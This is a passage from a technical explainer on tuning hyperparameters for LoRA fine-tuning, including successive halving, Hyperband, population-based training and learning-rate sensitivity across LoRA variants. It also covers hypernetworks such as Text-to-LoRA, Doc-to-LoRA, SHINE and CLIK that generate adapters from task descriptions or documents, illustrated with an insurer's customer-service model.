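| Round | Configurations | Units each has had by the end | Cost if runs restart | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | | | 108 | 81 |

Training all 27 configurations to the end would take 729 units. Successive halving uses about 15% of that if every round restarts from θ₀, and 11% if the remaining configurations continue from where they stopped. To resume a run, the insurer has to save the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, and plan the learning-rate schedule for the full run from the start.

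The saving depends on early scores predicting late ones. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that the best learning rate for Gemma-3-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, was about three times higher with 5,000 training examples than with 395,000. Early rounds therefore tend to favour learning rates that are somewhat too high for the full run. Warm-up can also make the first round's scores unreliable. Three passes over the insurer's answers at a batch size of 16 take about 940 steps, so one unit is about 35 steps, and a warm-up of 3% would use 28 of them.

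The insurer could start with fewer configurations and train each for longer, but it can't know the right balance in advance. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of search methods, describes this allocation of resources as the main drawback of successive halving. Hyperband addresses it by running several versions of successive halving with different balances. With a maximum of 27 units per configuration, the formula in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives four versions, which start with 27 configurations at 1 unit each, 12 at 3 units, 6 at 9 units and 4 at the full 27. Together they use 423 units with restarts, roughly four times as many as the version in the table.

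This protects the search against misleading early scores. According to *DEHB* (2021), Hyperband is provably no more than a constant factor slower than random search. But it still draws configurations at random, so over a long search it can fall behind methods that learn from earlier results. *DEHB* proposes an evolutionary version to correct this.

### Population-based training

The methods so far look for one set of settings to use throughout a run. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) changes them while training is under way. The insurer might train eight adapters in parallel, each with its own learning rate, and repeat this cycle:

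1. Train every adapter for a few hundred steps.
2. Score each one on the validation questions.
3. Replace a poor performer's weights and settings with those of a better one.
4. Change the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and continue training.

The search takes about as long as one training run if there is enough hardware to run all eight at once. It produces a set of weights and the schedule of settings that led to them. The method therefore fits the two-level formula only if λ stands for a whole schedule rather than one fixed set of values.

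A weakness of population based training is that it judges settings by their immediate results. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run and lower it late. Lowering the rate tends to improve the score at once, so population based training can lower it too early and produce a worse model than the hand-made schedule would have.

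### How a learning rate can produce a false winner

Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants, many with large reported gains. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of the weight change separately, had a reported gain of 37.2% over LoRA on commonsense reasoning. LoFT, which adjusts the optimiser, then had a reported further gain of 40.0% over DoRA. Lee and colleagues tested whether such gains remain after a proper hyperparameter search.

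They compared plain LoRA with up to nine variants on four open models: Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The tasks were mathematics, code, commonsense questions and following instructions, with between 15,000 and 104,000 training examples in the main runs. They tried learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻², usually with four values for every factor of ten. For some models and tasks, they also varied the rank from 4 to 256 and the batch size from 16 to 512. They compared all ten methods only on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B and on commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B. Most of the other comparisons covered plain LoRA and four variants, and the one on following instructions covered only LoRA and DoRA. For mathematics on Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 alone, they trained 540 models to test five methods at 12 learning rates and three batch sizes, with three runs of each combination.

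Once each method had its own best learning rate, the gains nearly vanished. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods peaked within 0.84 percentage points of one another. On commonsense reasoning with Gemma-3-1B, all ten peaked at about 37%. The spread on mathematics was 0.43 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.81 points for Llama-2-13B. The largest gap at any rank on Gemma-3-1B was 2.15 points, on code at rank 4. Repeats of the same Gemma configuration often differed by half a point or more, so many of these gaps are too small to rank the methods.

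The comparison between LoRA and PiSSA shows how a misleading result could arise. PiSSA starts its adapter from the strongest directions in the original weight matrix. These are the accuracies on mathematics for Llama-2-7B, at rank 128 and a batch size of 128:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.69% | 29.84% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32.62% | 35.31% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 35.66% | 31.59% |
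| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.00% | 27.83% |

A researcher who tested PiSSA and LoRA only at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would report a 7-point win for PiSSA, while one who tested them only at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ would report a 4-point win for LoRA. The two methods' best scores differ by 0.35 points.

Lee and colleagues trace the difference to curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a learning rate of 1/h reaches the minimum in one step, and any rate above 2/h makes training diverge. The one-weight network in the opening section has a curvature of 8, so 0.125 would have been ideal and 0.3 was above the limit of 0.25. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA began with about ten times LoRA's curvature and needed a learning rate about ten times lower. The relationship is only rough, since two other variants had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only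 about 18 times lower.

Few published comparisons guard against this problem. Lee and colleagues checked 64 papers on LoRA variants, and in 46 of them the researchers had tried fewer than three learning rates for the plain LoRA baseline. In only one paper had they tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. When each method is tested at a single learning rate, a better score for one is weak evidence that it is the better method, even if both used the same rate. To support that claim, researchers need to search for the best learning rate separately for each method and show that it lies inside the range they tried.

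Some variants may still be useful. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers swept the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%. They also note that some variants may reduce forgetting, which their scores do not measure. At a learning rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³, PiSSA still worked when LoRA had collapsed, so it may suit a developer who can't run a search. The best scores are slightly too high for all the methods, because the researchers picked them using accuracy on the test sets. The models were also base versions without instruction tuning, unlike the insurer's.

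For a developer with a small budget, the results suggest searching over the learning rate first. PiSSA on Gemma-3-1B reached at most 16.1% on mathematics at any batch size when the learning rate was fixed at 2 × 10⁻⁵, but about 20.6% at batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128 when the researchers tuned the learning rate for each. LoRA's best learning rate rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a batch size of 16 to 1.1 × 10⁻³ at 128. At batch sizes of 256 and above, even the best learning rate gave worse results. Raising the rank and training for longer both helped, provided the researchers retuned the learning rate.

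### Rules that replace part of the search

A good rule can narrow the search for a learning rate to a few values. The best-known rule is that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate under both methods on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that a ratio of 9.8 fitted them best. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that developers often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and wrongly conclude that it works poorly.

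The ratio seems to be higher, at about 15, for short runs of up to around 100 steps, though Thinking Machines describe this evidence as preliminary. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first, and the adapter learns more slowly than it will later. One pass through the insurer's data with a batch size of 64 would take about 80 steps, which counts as a short run. If a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is known to work for full fine-tuning of its model, the insurer could start at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and also try half and double that value.

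Nobody has fully explained the factor of ten. Thinking Machines tried to derive it and got a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α. For a width of 4,096 and α = 32, that ratio is 64, far from what they observed.

Theory has done better on how the best rate changes with rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, ask what learning rate keeps each step's effect on a layer's output the same size as the model grows. Write n for the layer's width, r for the rank, η for the learning rate and γ for the factor that multiplies BA, which is α/r in the usual form of LoRA. They replace Adam with a simpler optimiser that moves every entry of A and B by exactly η. Each of the r numbers that A produces adds up n of these movements, so it changes by about ηn. B then combines r such numbers, and its own entries have also moved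 by η. The effect on the output is therefore about

γ × r × η × ηn = γrnη²

Keeping this constant requires η to be proportional to 1/√(γrn). If γ is fixed, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. If γ is α/r with α fixed, r cancels out and the best rate doesn't depend on the rank.

This explains why earlier findings seem to conflict. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of 2 between ranks 4 and 512. Lee and colleagues set α equal to r, which fixes γ at 1, and found that rank 4 needed 5.6 times the learning rate of rank 256. The theory predicts a factor of 8, and the gap between the two figures is less than one step on their grid of learning rates. The *LoRA Primer* states that the best rate does not depend on rank, but it writes LoRA without the scaling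 factor that makes this true. An insurer that changes the LoRA rank should first check how its software sets α.

Chen, Villar and Hayou also studied a less common set-up in which B starts with random numbers, A starts at zero and γ is 1. The best learning rate is then proportional to 1/n, as it is for full fine-tuning. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion weights, a learning rate tuned with this form of LoRA usually worked for full fine-tuning without adjustment. A developer could therefore search with LoRA on cheaper hardware and use full fine-tuning only for the final run. The factor of ten applies to LoRA with the usual random A, not to this set-up.

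The theory treats one layer at a time and assumes that width and rank are both very large. It predicts how the best rate scales but not its value, so the insurer still needs one search, or a borrowed value, to start from. In the experiments, the best rate generally changed in the predicted direction, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the same best rate at ranks 16 and 64, where the theory predicts that the rates differ by a factor of 2.

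### Settings that need no training

Some settings affect a model's answers only after training is over. One is the sampling temperature T, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens when it writes an answer. If the model gives token i a probability p_i, the software samples with probability

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes, lower values favour the likeliest token, and at zero the software always picks it.

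Another is the strength of a loaded adapter. The insurer can run its model with

W′ = W + s(α/r)BA

and choose s freely. At s = 0 it has the starting model, at s = 1 the fine-tuned one, and at s = 0.5 a model with half the weight change. Half the change need not produce half the effect, because the layers after this one do not respond in proportion. Choosing s also differs from choosing α before training. A different α leads training to a different A and B, while s only scales the ones that training produced. The shrinking of intruder dimensions by Shuttleworth and colleagues was a selective version of the same idea.

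Both settings are hyperparameters in the sense used here, because the insurer chooses them outside the training run and can search for the values that score best. But they leave the inner level with nothing to do. In the general two-level problem of Franceschi and colleagues, the outer score may depend on the weights and directly on λ. For ordinary training settings, λ affects the score only through the weights. For temperature and adapter strength, the stored weights stay the same and λ affects the score directly:

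find λ such that L_val(θ, λ) is low, with θ fixed

Hyperparameter optimisation therefore depends on fine-tuning only when it searches over training settings. When it searches over temperature, it can adapt the starting model without fine-tuning. Each trial needs only forward passes, so the insurer can test many closely spaced values, and it can still save work by testing poor values on fewer questions. The score has to come from answers that the model writes at each temperature, because the usual loss on approved answers is computed at T = 1 and would be the same for every temperature.

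What the model has already learned limits what such a search can achieve. Suppose the correct deadline is 14 days, and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.90, "14" a probability of 0.05 and one other token the remaining 0.05. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of "14" to about 0.16, but "30" remains the most likely token at 0.68. No temperature can reverse their order. Changing an adapter's strength can, but only if somebody has already trained or generated an adapter that favours the right answer.

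## Hypernetworks: a second network that generates the weights

A hypernetwork can produce an adapter that favours the right answer without a training run on the insurer's data. It computes the adapter in a single forward pass, from a description of the job or from the policy document itself. This is difficult because an adapter contains millions of numbers, which have to work together inside a model that someone else trained.

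### From whole matrices to small changes

The idea is older than the name. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a "slow" network could produce weight changes for a "fast" one to suit the context, and he tried this in small experiments. In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le trained such pairs of networks by gradient descent on the image and text tasks of their time. In their simpler design, each layer j of the main network has a short list of numbers z_j, called its embedding, and the hypernetwork g turns this list into the layer's weight matrix:

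K_j = g(z_j)

Training sets the embeddings as well as the weights of g. On images of handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 weights and an embedding of four numbers generated a layer of 12,544 weights. The main network classified 99.24% of test images correctly, compared with 99.28% for conventional training. This design reduces the number of trained weights, but it doesn't adapt anything, because after training a given embedding always produces the same matrix.

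Ha, Dai and Le's other design, for recurrent networks, does adapt the weights to the input. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, and at each step the hypernetwork generates new weights from what the network has processed so far. Generating whole weight matrices took too much memory, so they kept one fixed matrix and generated only a scaling factor for each of its rows.

*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) gives the general training objective. In the notation used here, it is

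min_φ E_{c,x,y} [L(f(x; H_φ(c)), y)]

where f(x; θ) is the main network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and y is the desired output. The average runs over many conditioning inputs c, so a single φ has to produce good weights for all of them. If training goes well, it also produces good weights for inputs that were not in the training data.

For a large language model, H cannot output whole matrices. If the hypernetwork's last layer receives 512 numbers, it needs 512 × 16,777,216 weights, or 8.6 billion, to output one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. That is more than the insurer's entire model has. A rank-8 LoRA change to the same matrix has only 65,536 numbers, so the last layer needs only 34 million weights, and the hypernetwork can reuse them for every layer of the language model. LoRA also makes the task easier to learn, because an output of zero leaves the starting model intact, whereas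 a hypernetwork that generates complete weights has to reproduce everything the model has learned.

According to Han and colleagues, early hypernetworks mostly generated full weights for small networks, and later ones generated other kinds of output. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated an older type of adapter, made of small modules added inside each layer. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generated LoRA matrices from a list of a dialect's grammatical features. This may have been the first time a hypernetwork was used to generate LoRA adapters for a new domain.

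### Text-to-LoRA: from a description to an adapter

Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues built in 2025, needs only a plain-language description of the task. It works as follows:

1. A separate text encoder turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The software appends two learned vectors. One labels the type of matrix to change, which is either the query or the value matrix of an attention layer. The other labels the layer's position in the model.
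3. The hypernetwork, a small stack of MLP layers, turns the combined vector into A and B for that matrix.
4. The software does this for every matrix in one batch and loads the resulting adapter into the model.

With f(z) for the encoded description, m for the type of matrix and l for the layer, this is

ΔW_{m,l} = H_φ([f(z), E_m, E_l])

A model with 32 layers has 64 combinations of m and l. The description is the same for all 64, so the hypernetwork uses the labels to produce a different change for each.

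Most of the experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, for which a rank-8 adapter has 3.4 million numbers. The researchers built the hypernetwork in three sizes. The large version outputs A and B together and has 55 million weights. The medium version outputs one matrix at a time and has 34 million, and the small version outputs one row at a time and has 5 million.

### Copying adapters or training through the task

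The hypernetwork can learn by reconstruction, which means copying adapters that fine-tuning has already produced. The loss is the average absolute difference between each number in the existing adapter and the corresponding number in the generated one:

L = E_i |ΔW_i − H_φ(z_i)|

Alternatively, the hypernetwork can learn from the task loss, which is the usual supervised loss on examples of the task, using the four-step procedure in the opening section.

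Reconstruction works well for tasks seen in training. Charakorn and colleagues fine-tuned one adapter for each of nine benchmarks. These averaged 73.3, compared with 73.5 for the medium hypernetwork's copies and 73.0 for the small one's. An inexact copy was sometimes better than the original. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the fine-tuned adapter had overfitted and scored 69.9, below the starting model's 72.8, but the small hypernetwork's copy scored 84.2. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the same hypernetwork's copy scored 8 points below the original. Errors also grew with the number of adapters, and with several hundred, the copies kept only about 65% of the originals' performance.

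Reconstruction failed on unseen tasks. Fine-tuning can produce quite different weights for two related tasks, so similar descriptions need not have similar adapters, and the hypernetwork has no pattern to extend to a new description. The task loss avoids this problem because any adapter that produces good answers has a low loss, whatever its weights.

The large version of Text-to-LoRA, trained through the task loss, achieved the average of 67.7 given in the opening section on ten benchmarks that it had not seen. For a harder comparison than a prompt, the researchers trained a single ordinary LoRA adapter on all the training tasks together and used it unchanged on every benchmark. This shared adapter averaged 66.3, a gain of 10.5 points over the starting model without generating any weights, compared with 11.9 points for the large version of Text-to-LoRA. The small version averaged 65.9, slightly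 below the shared adapter.

Adapters fine-tuned on each benchmark's own data still did better than generated ones, averaging 73.3 against 70.8 on the nine benchmarks where both figures exist. The gap is this small only because the fine-tuned adapters did unusually badly on two of the nine, PIQA and Winogrande (a test of ambiguous pronouns). On the other seven, the averages are 77.0 and 70.2. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short scene: the fine-tuned adapter scored 92.6 and the generated one 66.5. An insurer with several thousand approved answers would probably get a better adapter by training on them than by generating one from a description of the job.

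A description also contains few facts. The paragraph the insurer gives the hypernetwork may mention that customers will ask about deadlines, but it doesn't include the deadlines themselves.

### Doc-to-LoRA: training on what the model answers with the document

Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, takes the document itself as its conditioning input. It builds on context distillation, which can also put a document into a model's weights without a hypernetwork. The software places the document c in the prompt, asks questions x about it and records the answers y along with the probabilities the model gave to each token. It then trains an adapter so that the model gives similar probabilities when the document is absent:

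min_{θ_c} E_{x,y} [KL(p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ_c}(y | x))]

Researchers call the model with the document the teacher and the model without it the student, although both start from the same weights θ. Suppose the question is how soon a customer must report a theft. With the policy in its prompt, the teacher gives "14" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.1. Without the policy, the student gives the reverse, and the KL divergence is 1.76. An adapter that changes the student's probabilities to 0.8 for "14" and 0.2 for "30" lowers the divergence to 0.04.

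Ordinary context distillation needs a new training run for every document. Charakorn and colleagues instead train a hypernetwork to output an adapter that has roughly the same effect:

min_φ E_{c,x,y} [KL(p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H_φ(c)}(y | x))]

They used about 3.2 million passages, most of them educational web pages. For each web page, a model with 12 billion weights wrote ten questions. Gemma-2-2b-it, the model the adapters were for, then answered the questions with the passage in its prompt. Nobody had to write approved answers, so a developer could extend the method to fields that have no fine-tuning data.

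The weakness of this scheme is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes. If the starting model misreads an exclusion clause in its prompt, the hypernetwork learns to reproduce the misreading. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) object to context distillation for this reason in *Internalizer* and train on correct text instead. However, the direct comparison in *Doc-to-LoRA* favours distillation. Halfway through training, a hypernetwork trained with the KL objective reached 81.9% of the in-context score on SQuAD, a test of questions about short Wikipedia passages. One trained to predict the recorded answers token by token reached 76.3%. A plausible reason is that the teacher's probabilities also show how likely it found the alternatives to each token, while a recorded answer gives only the correct token.

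### From a document of any length to matrices of fixed size

The frozen language model processes the document first, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from each layer as its input. There is one list of activations per token, so a long document gives far more lists than a short one, yet A and B must always have the same shape. Cross-attention solves this problem. The hypernetwork has r learned queries, where r is the rank of the adapter. Each query gives every token in the document a weight according to how well the two match, and then takes the weighted average of the information from those tokens. The result is r vectors for a document of any length:

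U_l = CrossAttention(Q, Z_{l−1})

Here Q is the set of queries and Z_{l−1} contains the activations that enter layer l. A final layer turns each of the r vectors into one row of A and one column of B. In the main experiments, the hypernetwork has 309 million weights. It repeats the cross-attention eight times and generates a rank-8 adapter for the last matrix of the MLP in each layer.

For a long document, the software cuts the text into K chunks, generates an adapter for each and joins them along the rank. It stacks the A matrices on top of one another and places the B matrices side by side, so that

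BA = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + … + B_KA_K

Four chunks at rank 8 therefore give an adapter of rank 32, and capacity grows with the length of the text. But the hypernetwork processes each chunk alone. If a policy defines "theft" in one chunk and states the deadline in another, each chunk's adapter is generated without information from the other chunk, and the language model has to connect the two when it answers.

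### How accurately Doc-to-LoRA recalls a document

Charakorn and colleagues first hid a sentence containing a four-digit number in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asked the model for the number. Gemma-2-2b-it has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, and its accuracy collapsed when the text was longer. When the model used an adapter generated from the text, without the text in its prompt, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens.

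This is good evidence that joining chunks works far beyond the training length, but weaker evidence about understanding documents. The researchers trained this hypernetwork separately, on correct answers rather than by distillation, and used the same question in training and testing, so it only had to learn to find one kind of sentence.

The main tests used ordinary questions and scored the answers with ROUGE-L F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer and falls if the answer omits words or adds unnecessary ones.

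| Test | What it contains | Score with the document in the prompt | Doc-to-LoRA, as a share of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Facts from a short passage | 86.9 | 82.5% |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 74.6 | 90.6% |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 45.4 | 65.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Combining facts from several articles | 33.9 | 85.7% |
| QASPER | Questions about research papers | 38.4 | 53.4% |
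| MultiFieldQA | Long documents from several fields | 39.4 | 48.1% |

A model can answer some questions without the document, so the baseline for these shares is above zero. On SQuAD, Gemma-2-2b-it's answers without the passage contained about 21% as many of the reference words as its answers with it. The figures for the last three tests are even harder to interpret, because some documents ran to 32,000 tokens and the researchers had to truncate them to fit the prompt. The hypernetwork's training examples were at most 2,344 tokens long.

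An insurance policy is more like the documents in QASPER and MultiFieldQA than a SQuAD paragraph, and on those two tests the generated adapter lost about half the score. The results also depend on the starting model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the adapters worked well for short passages: the answers contained 83.5% of the reference words, compared with 91.9% when the passage was in the prompt. On long documents, the same model did about as well with the adapters as it did without the document. Every other method of putting the documents into its weights also failed, and Charakorn and colleagues could not explain why.

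Some of the loss comes from the size of the adapter. At rank 16, the share rose to 89.6% on SQuAD and 71.1% on DROP, and stayed about the same on ROPES. Leaving all three datasets out of the hypernetwork's training data lowered its share only on DROP, to 57.4%, and it did slightly better on SQuAD and ROPES.

Doc-to-LoRA also did better than ordinary context distillation when distillation used only 100 generated questions per passage. On 100 SQuAD questions, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86.6% of the in-context score, and distillation reached 65.0%. With hundreds or thousands of generated questions per passage, distillation would probably overtake Doc-to-LoRA, but it would take far longer to process each document.

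The researchers trained a version of the hypernetwork on activations from a model that handles both images and text, using only text. The most surprising result came when they gave that model photographs: the generated adapters enabled a text-only language model to choose the correct label out of ten 75% of the time.

### SHINE: passing information between layers

In Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for an early layer depends only on activations from that depth or below. In gradient descent, the update to an early layer also depends on the later layers, because the gradient passes back through them. Liu and colleagues designed SHINE to restore this dependence on later layers.

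SHINE appends learned memory tokens to the document and runs both through the language model, which carries an extra trained adapter for this step. The memory tokens' activations at every layer form a grid, with one row per layer and one column per token. A small transformer processes the grid, alternating between attention along the columns, which connects layers, and attention along the rows, which connects tokens within a layer. This lets information from deep layers reach the adapter generated for a shallow layer.

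SHINE uses the numbers in the final grid directly as the entries of A and B, so it needs no large output layer. For Qwen3-8B, a rank-8 adapter on all the main matrices needs 606,208 numbers per layer. The model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so 148 memory tokens supply exactly enough.

Training also differs from Doc-to-LoRA's. It begins with 6 billion tokens of general text. In half of the examples, the model has to reproduce the text using the generated adapter. In the other half, the hypernetwork receives the text without its last 10% to 30%, and the model has to reproduce the full text, including the missing part. Training then continues on questions with reference answers.

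On SQuAD, SHINE reached an F1 score of 63.6, compared with 86.8 for the model with the passage in its prompt and 22.0 for the model without it. Generative Adapter, an earlier hypernetwork, scored 70.3. SHINE was stronger on questions that combine several facts. On HotpotQA it scored 59.0, compared with 40.8 for Generative Adapter and 68.7 for the model with the documents in its prompt. On 2WikiMultihopQA, SHINE scored 60.2 and the model with the documents in its prompt scored 48.7. Some of that lead probably reflects the style of the answers, because SHINE had extra training on question-answering data and the prompted model did not.

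Long inputs were again a problem. When Liu and colleagues surrounded the SQuAD passages with unrelated ones, up to about 2,000 tokens, SHINE's score fell to 37.5, while the model with the text in its prompt still scored 84.9. They also built a version for long documents in which each chunk alters how SHINE encodes the next. On the long version of HotpotQA, this version scored 32.7. The model scored 27.0 without the documents and 55.9 with them, so the adapter achieved about a fifth of the improvement that came from giving the model the documents. The researchers think more training would help.

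### A comparison on the same model and data

The published scores for Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE come from different language models, training data and prompts, so they do not show which design is better. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained both on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same web passages and questions, had them generate adapters of the same shape, and compared the two with their own hypernetwork, CLIK.

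CLIK cuts all the A and B matrices of the adapter into small blocks of equal size and generates the blocks together. A transformer alternates between attention across layers, attention within a layer and cross-attention to the whole document. CLIK thus combines Doc-to-LoRA's direct access to every token of the document with SHINE's exchange of information between layers. It also uses context distillation, as Doc-to-LoRA does. In these results, precision is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

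| | SQuAD F1 | SQuAD precision | SQuAD recall | Average F1 on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | 71.1 | 67.4 | 89.6 | 50.4 |
| CLIK | 46.3 | 39.4 | 81.7 | 30.0 |
| SHINE | 35.2 | not reported | not reported | 21.2 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 29.6 | 20.2 | 79.1 | 13.6 |
| No document | 15.1 | not reported | not reported | 16.8 |

CLIK led on all six tests but remained well behind the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA's average was lower than a model's with no document, which seems at odds with its published results. Precision and recall largely explain the discrepancy. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained nearly as many of the right words as CLIK's but many more unnecessary ones. On ROPES, they included 90% of the reference words, compared with 79% for CLIK, but still had a much lower F1.

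Much of CLIK's lead therefore comes from following the instruction to output only the answer, and less from remembering more of the document. The retraining may also have put Doc-to-LoRA at a disadvantage, because many questions in its original training came with instructions such as to answer without explanation, and the data that Zhong and colleagues used had none. All the retrained systems were trained without these instructions, but the published Doc-to-LoRA had relied on them. An insurer would care about both recall and following instructions, since a correct deadline buried in irrelevant text can mislead a customer, but would need to test them separately.

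Size doesn't explain the ranking. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged both rivals to CLIK's 1 billion weights, Doc-to-LoRA's average barely changed, at 13.7, and SHINE's rose to 25.3. CLIK used more computing time in training than either of them, but a reduced version, CLIK-B, used less than any of the others and still averaged 26.4. CLIK-B learns most of the adapter once and shares it among all documents. For each new document it generates only the B matrices for the last matrix in each MLP, 1.5 million numbers instead of 21 million. It lost only 2 points on SQuAD, so most of the information an adapter needs for a simple passage seems to fit in that small part. It lost more on questions that combine several facts.

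*Latent Merger* (2026), which is mainly about combining adapters, found a related pattern in Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE. The adapters they generate for different documents lie in compact regions of the space of possible adapters, whereas adapters fine-tuned on separate documents point in nearly unrelated directions. This fits the failure of Text-to-LoRA's reconstruction training, in which the hypernetwork was trained to predict fine-tuned adapters directly.

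### Larger models and other inputs

Nearly all of these experiments used language models with 2 to 8 billion weights, and the largest in earlier work on turning context into weights had 14 billion. Devine and colleagues, at the company Interval, generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. They kept at least about 90% of the hypernetwork independent of any particular language model. A thin entry layer converts a model's activations to a common size, and a thin exit layer converts the results to the shape of that model's matrices. The hypernetwork receives each layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth, so models with different numbers of layers can share it. This design let them train mostly on small models before moving to the large one. Doc-to-LoRA, by contrast, needs a newly trained hypernetwork for each language model.

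On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the large model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with a generated adapter and 63.4% without one. Before each prediction, the test supplies all the correct earlier tokens, which is why the model does fairly well even without an adapter. The score doesn't measure whether the model would answer a question correctly. With an adapter, the model could predict most of a policy correctly but get the deadline wrong, since the deadline may be a single token. For this reason, the training gives extra weight to difficult tokens such as names and numbers. The result comes from the company's own preprint, and it is better evidence that adapters can be generated at this scale than of how useful they are.

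Other work changes the conditioning input. *Parametric Skills* (2026) starts from SHINE's pretraining and generates adapters from written descriptions of an AI agent's skills. *vSFT* notes that all such systems are attractive in practice because a user can store and edit the text and generate the adapter only when needed.

### Two cases at the edge of the definition

If a hypernetwork is any network that outputs another network's weights, then some hypernetworks do not offer a separate way to adapt a model. The systems above differ because they generate a new adapter from a new conditioning input without further training.

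HypeLoRA fails this test. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, generated LoRA matrices for RoBERTa, a small language model used here for classification. The only input to their hypernetwork is a learned embedding for each matrix to be generated, for example

A for the query matrix in layer l = H_φ(e_l)

HypeLoRA trains φ and the embeddings on one task at a time with the usual loss. Once training ends, the embeddings are fixed and the hypernetwork can produce only one adapter, so the developer has to train it again for a new task. HypeLoRA is therefore fine-tuning in another parameterisation. Its gradient steps change φ, which determines A and B, whereas ordinary LoRA changes A and B directly. Training the digit classifier in *HyperNetworks*, the original example of a hypernetwork, is likewise ordinary training in another parameterisation.

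A different parameterisation can still affect the result, because a change to φ alters every layer's adapter at once. Trojan and Gebala hoped this would make the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, but they found no consistent improvement, and task scores were similar to those of ordinary LoRA. The method also didn't necessarily save weights. From the dimensions they give, the last layer of one version of the hypernetwork has 12.6 million weights, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same matrices has about 0.3 million. That version also needed a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while a transformer version used 4 × 10⁻⁴, so the hypernetwork added hyperparameters of its own.

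The other case joins hypernetworks to hyperparameter search. Lorraine and Duvenaud (2018), in *Stochastic Hyperparameter Optimization through Hypernetworks*, use the settings λ as the conditioning input. Their hypernetwork learns to output the weights that training under those settings would produce:

find φ such that H_φ(λ) ≈ θ*(λ)

The search can then use the gradient of L_val(H_φ(λ)) to adjust λ, without a separate training run for each trial. In the ridge regression example from the previous section, the best weight for a penalty λ is 3/(1 + λ), and the validation error is (w − 2)². Suppose a hypernetwork has learned this formula for the best weight. At λ = 0 it outputs w = 3, and the slope of the validation error with respect to λ is −6, so the search increases the penalty. The slope reaches zero at λ = 0.5, where w = 2, the same answer that the two-level search gave.

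In practice the hypernetwork has to learn the formula, so Lorraine and Duvenaud train φ and adjust λ together. The thesis *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) describes this as collapsing the nested search into one, and reports that the method could tune thousands of hyperparameters. Follow-up work, beginning with Self-Tuning Networks in 2019, extended the method to larger networks and more kinds of setting.

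Unlike HypeLoRA, this system passes the test, since it generates new weights for a new λ without further training. But the new weights are for the same task and data, so the system replaces the inner training runs of a search and doesn't adapt the model to a new document or job. In its basic form, it also suits only settings that change where the minimum of the training loss lies, such as the strength of a penalty. The learning rate doesn't move that minimum, so the insurer would still have to search for it in the usual way.

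## What each method costs

Doc-to-LoRA can generate an adapter in a fraction of a second, but only after days of training its hypernetwork. Fine-tuning skips that preparation, but every new task needs its own training run. A fair comparison therefore has to count the initial training and the work for each new task separately, and include the cost of answering each question and the staff time spent on data and testing.

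| | Preparation, paid once | Each new task | Each question | Data and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | Writing the prompt | Processing the added text, or keeping it in memory | Test questions |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | None | One training run | Nothing extra after merging | Thousands of approved answers and test questions |
| Fine-tuning with a search over 27 configurations | None | The equivalent of 3 to 27 training runs | Nothing extra after merging | The same, plus validation questions |
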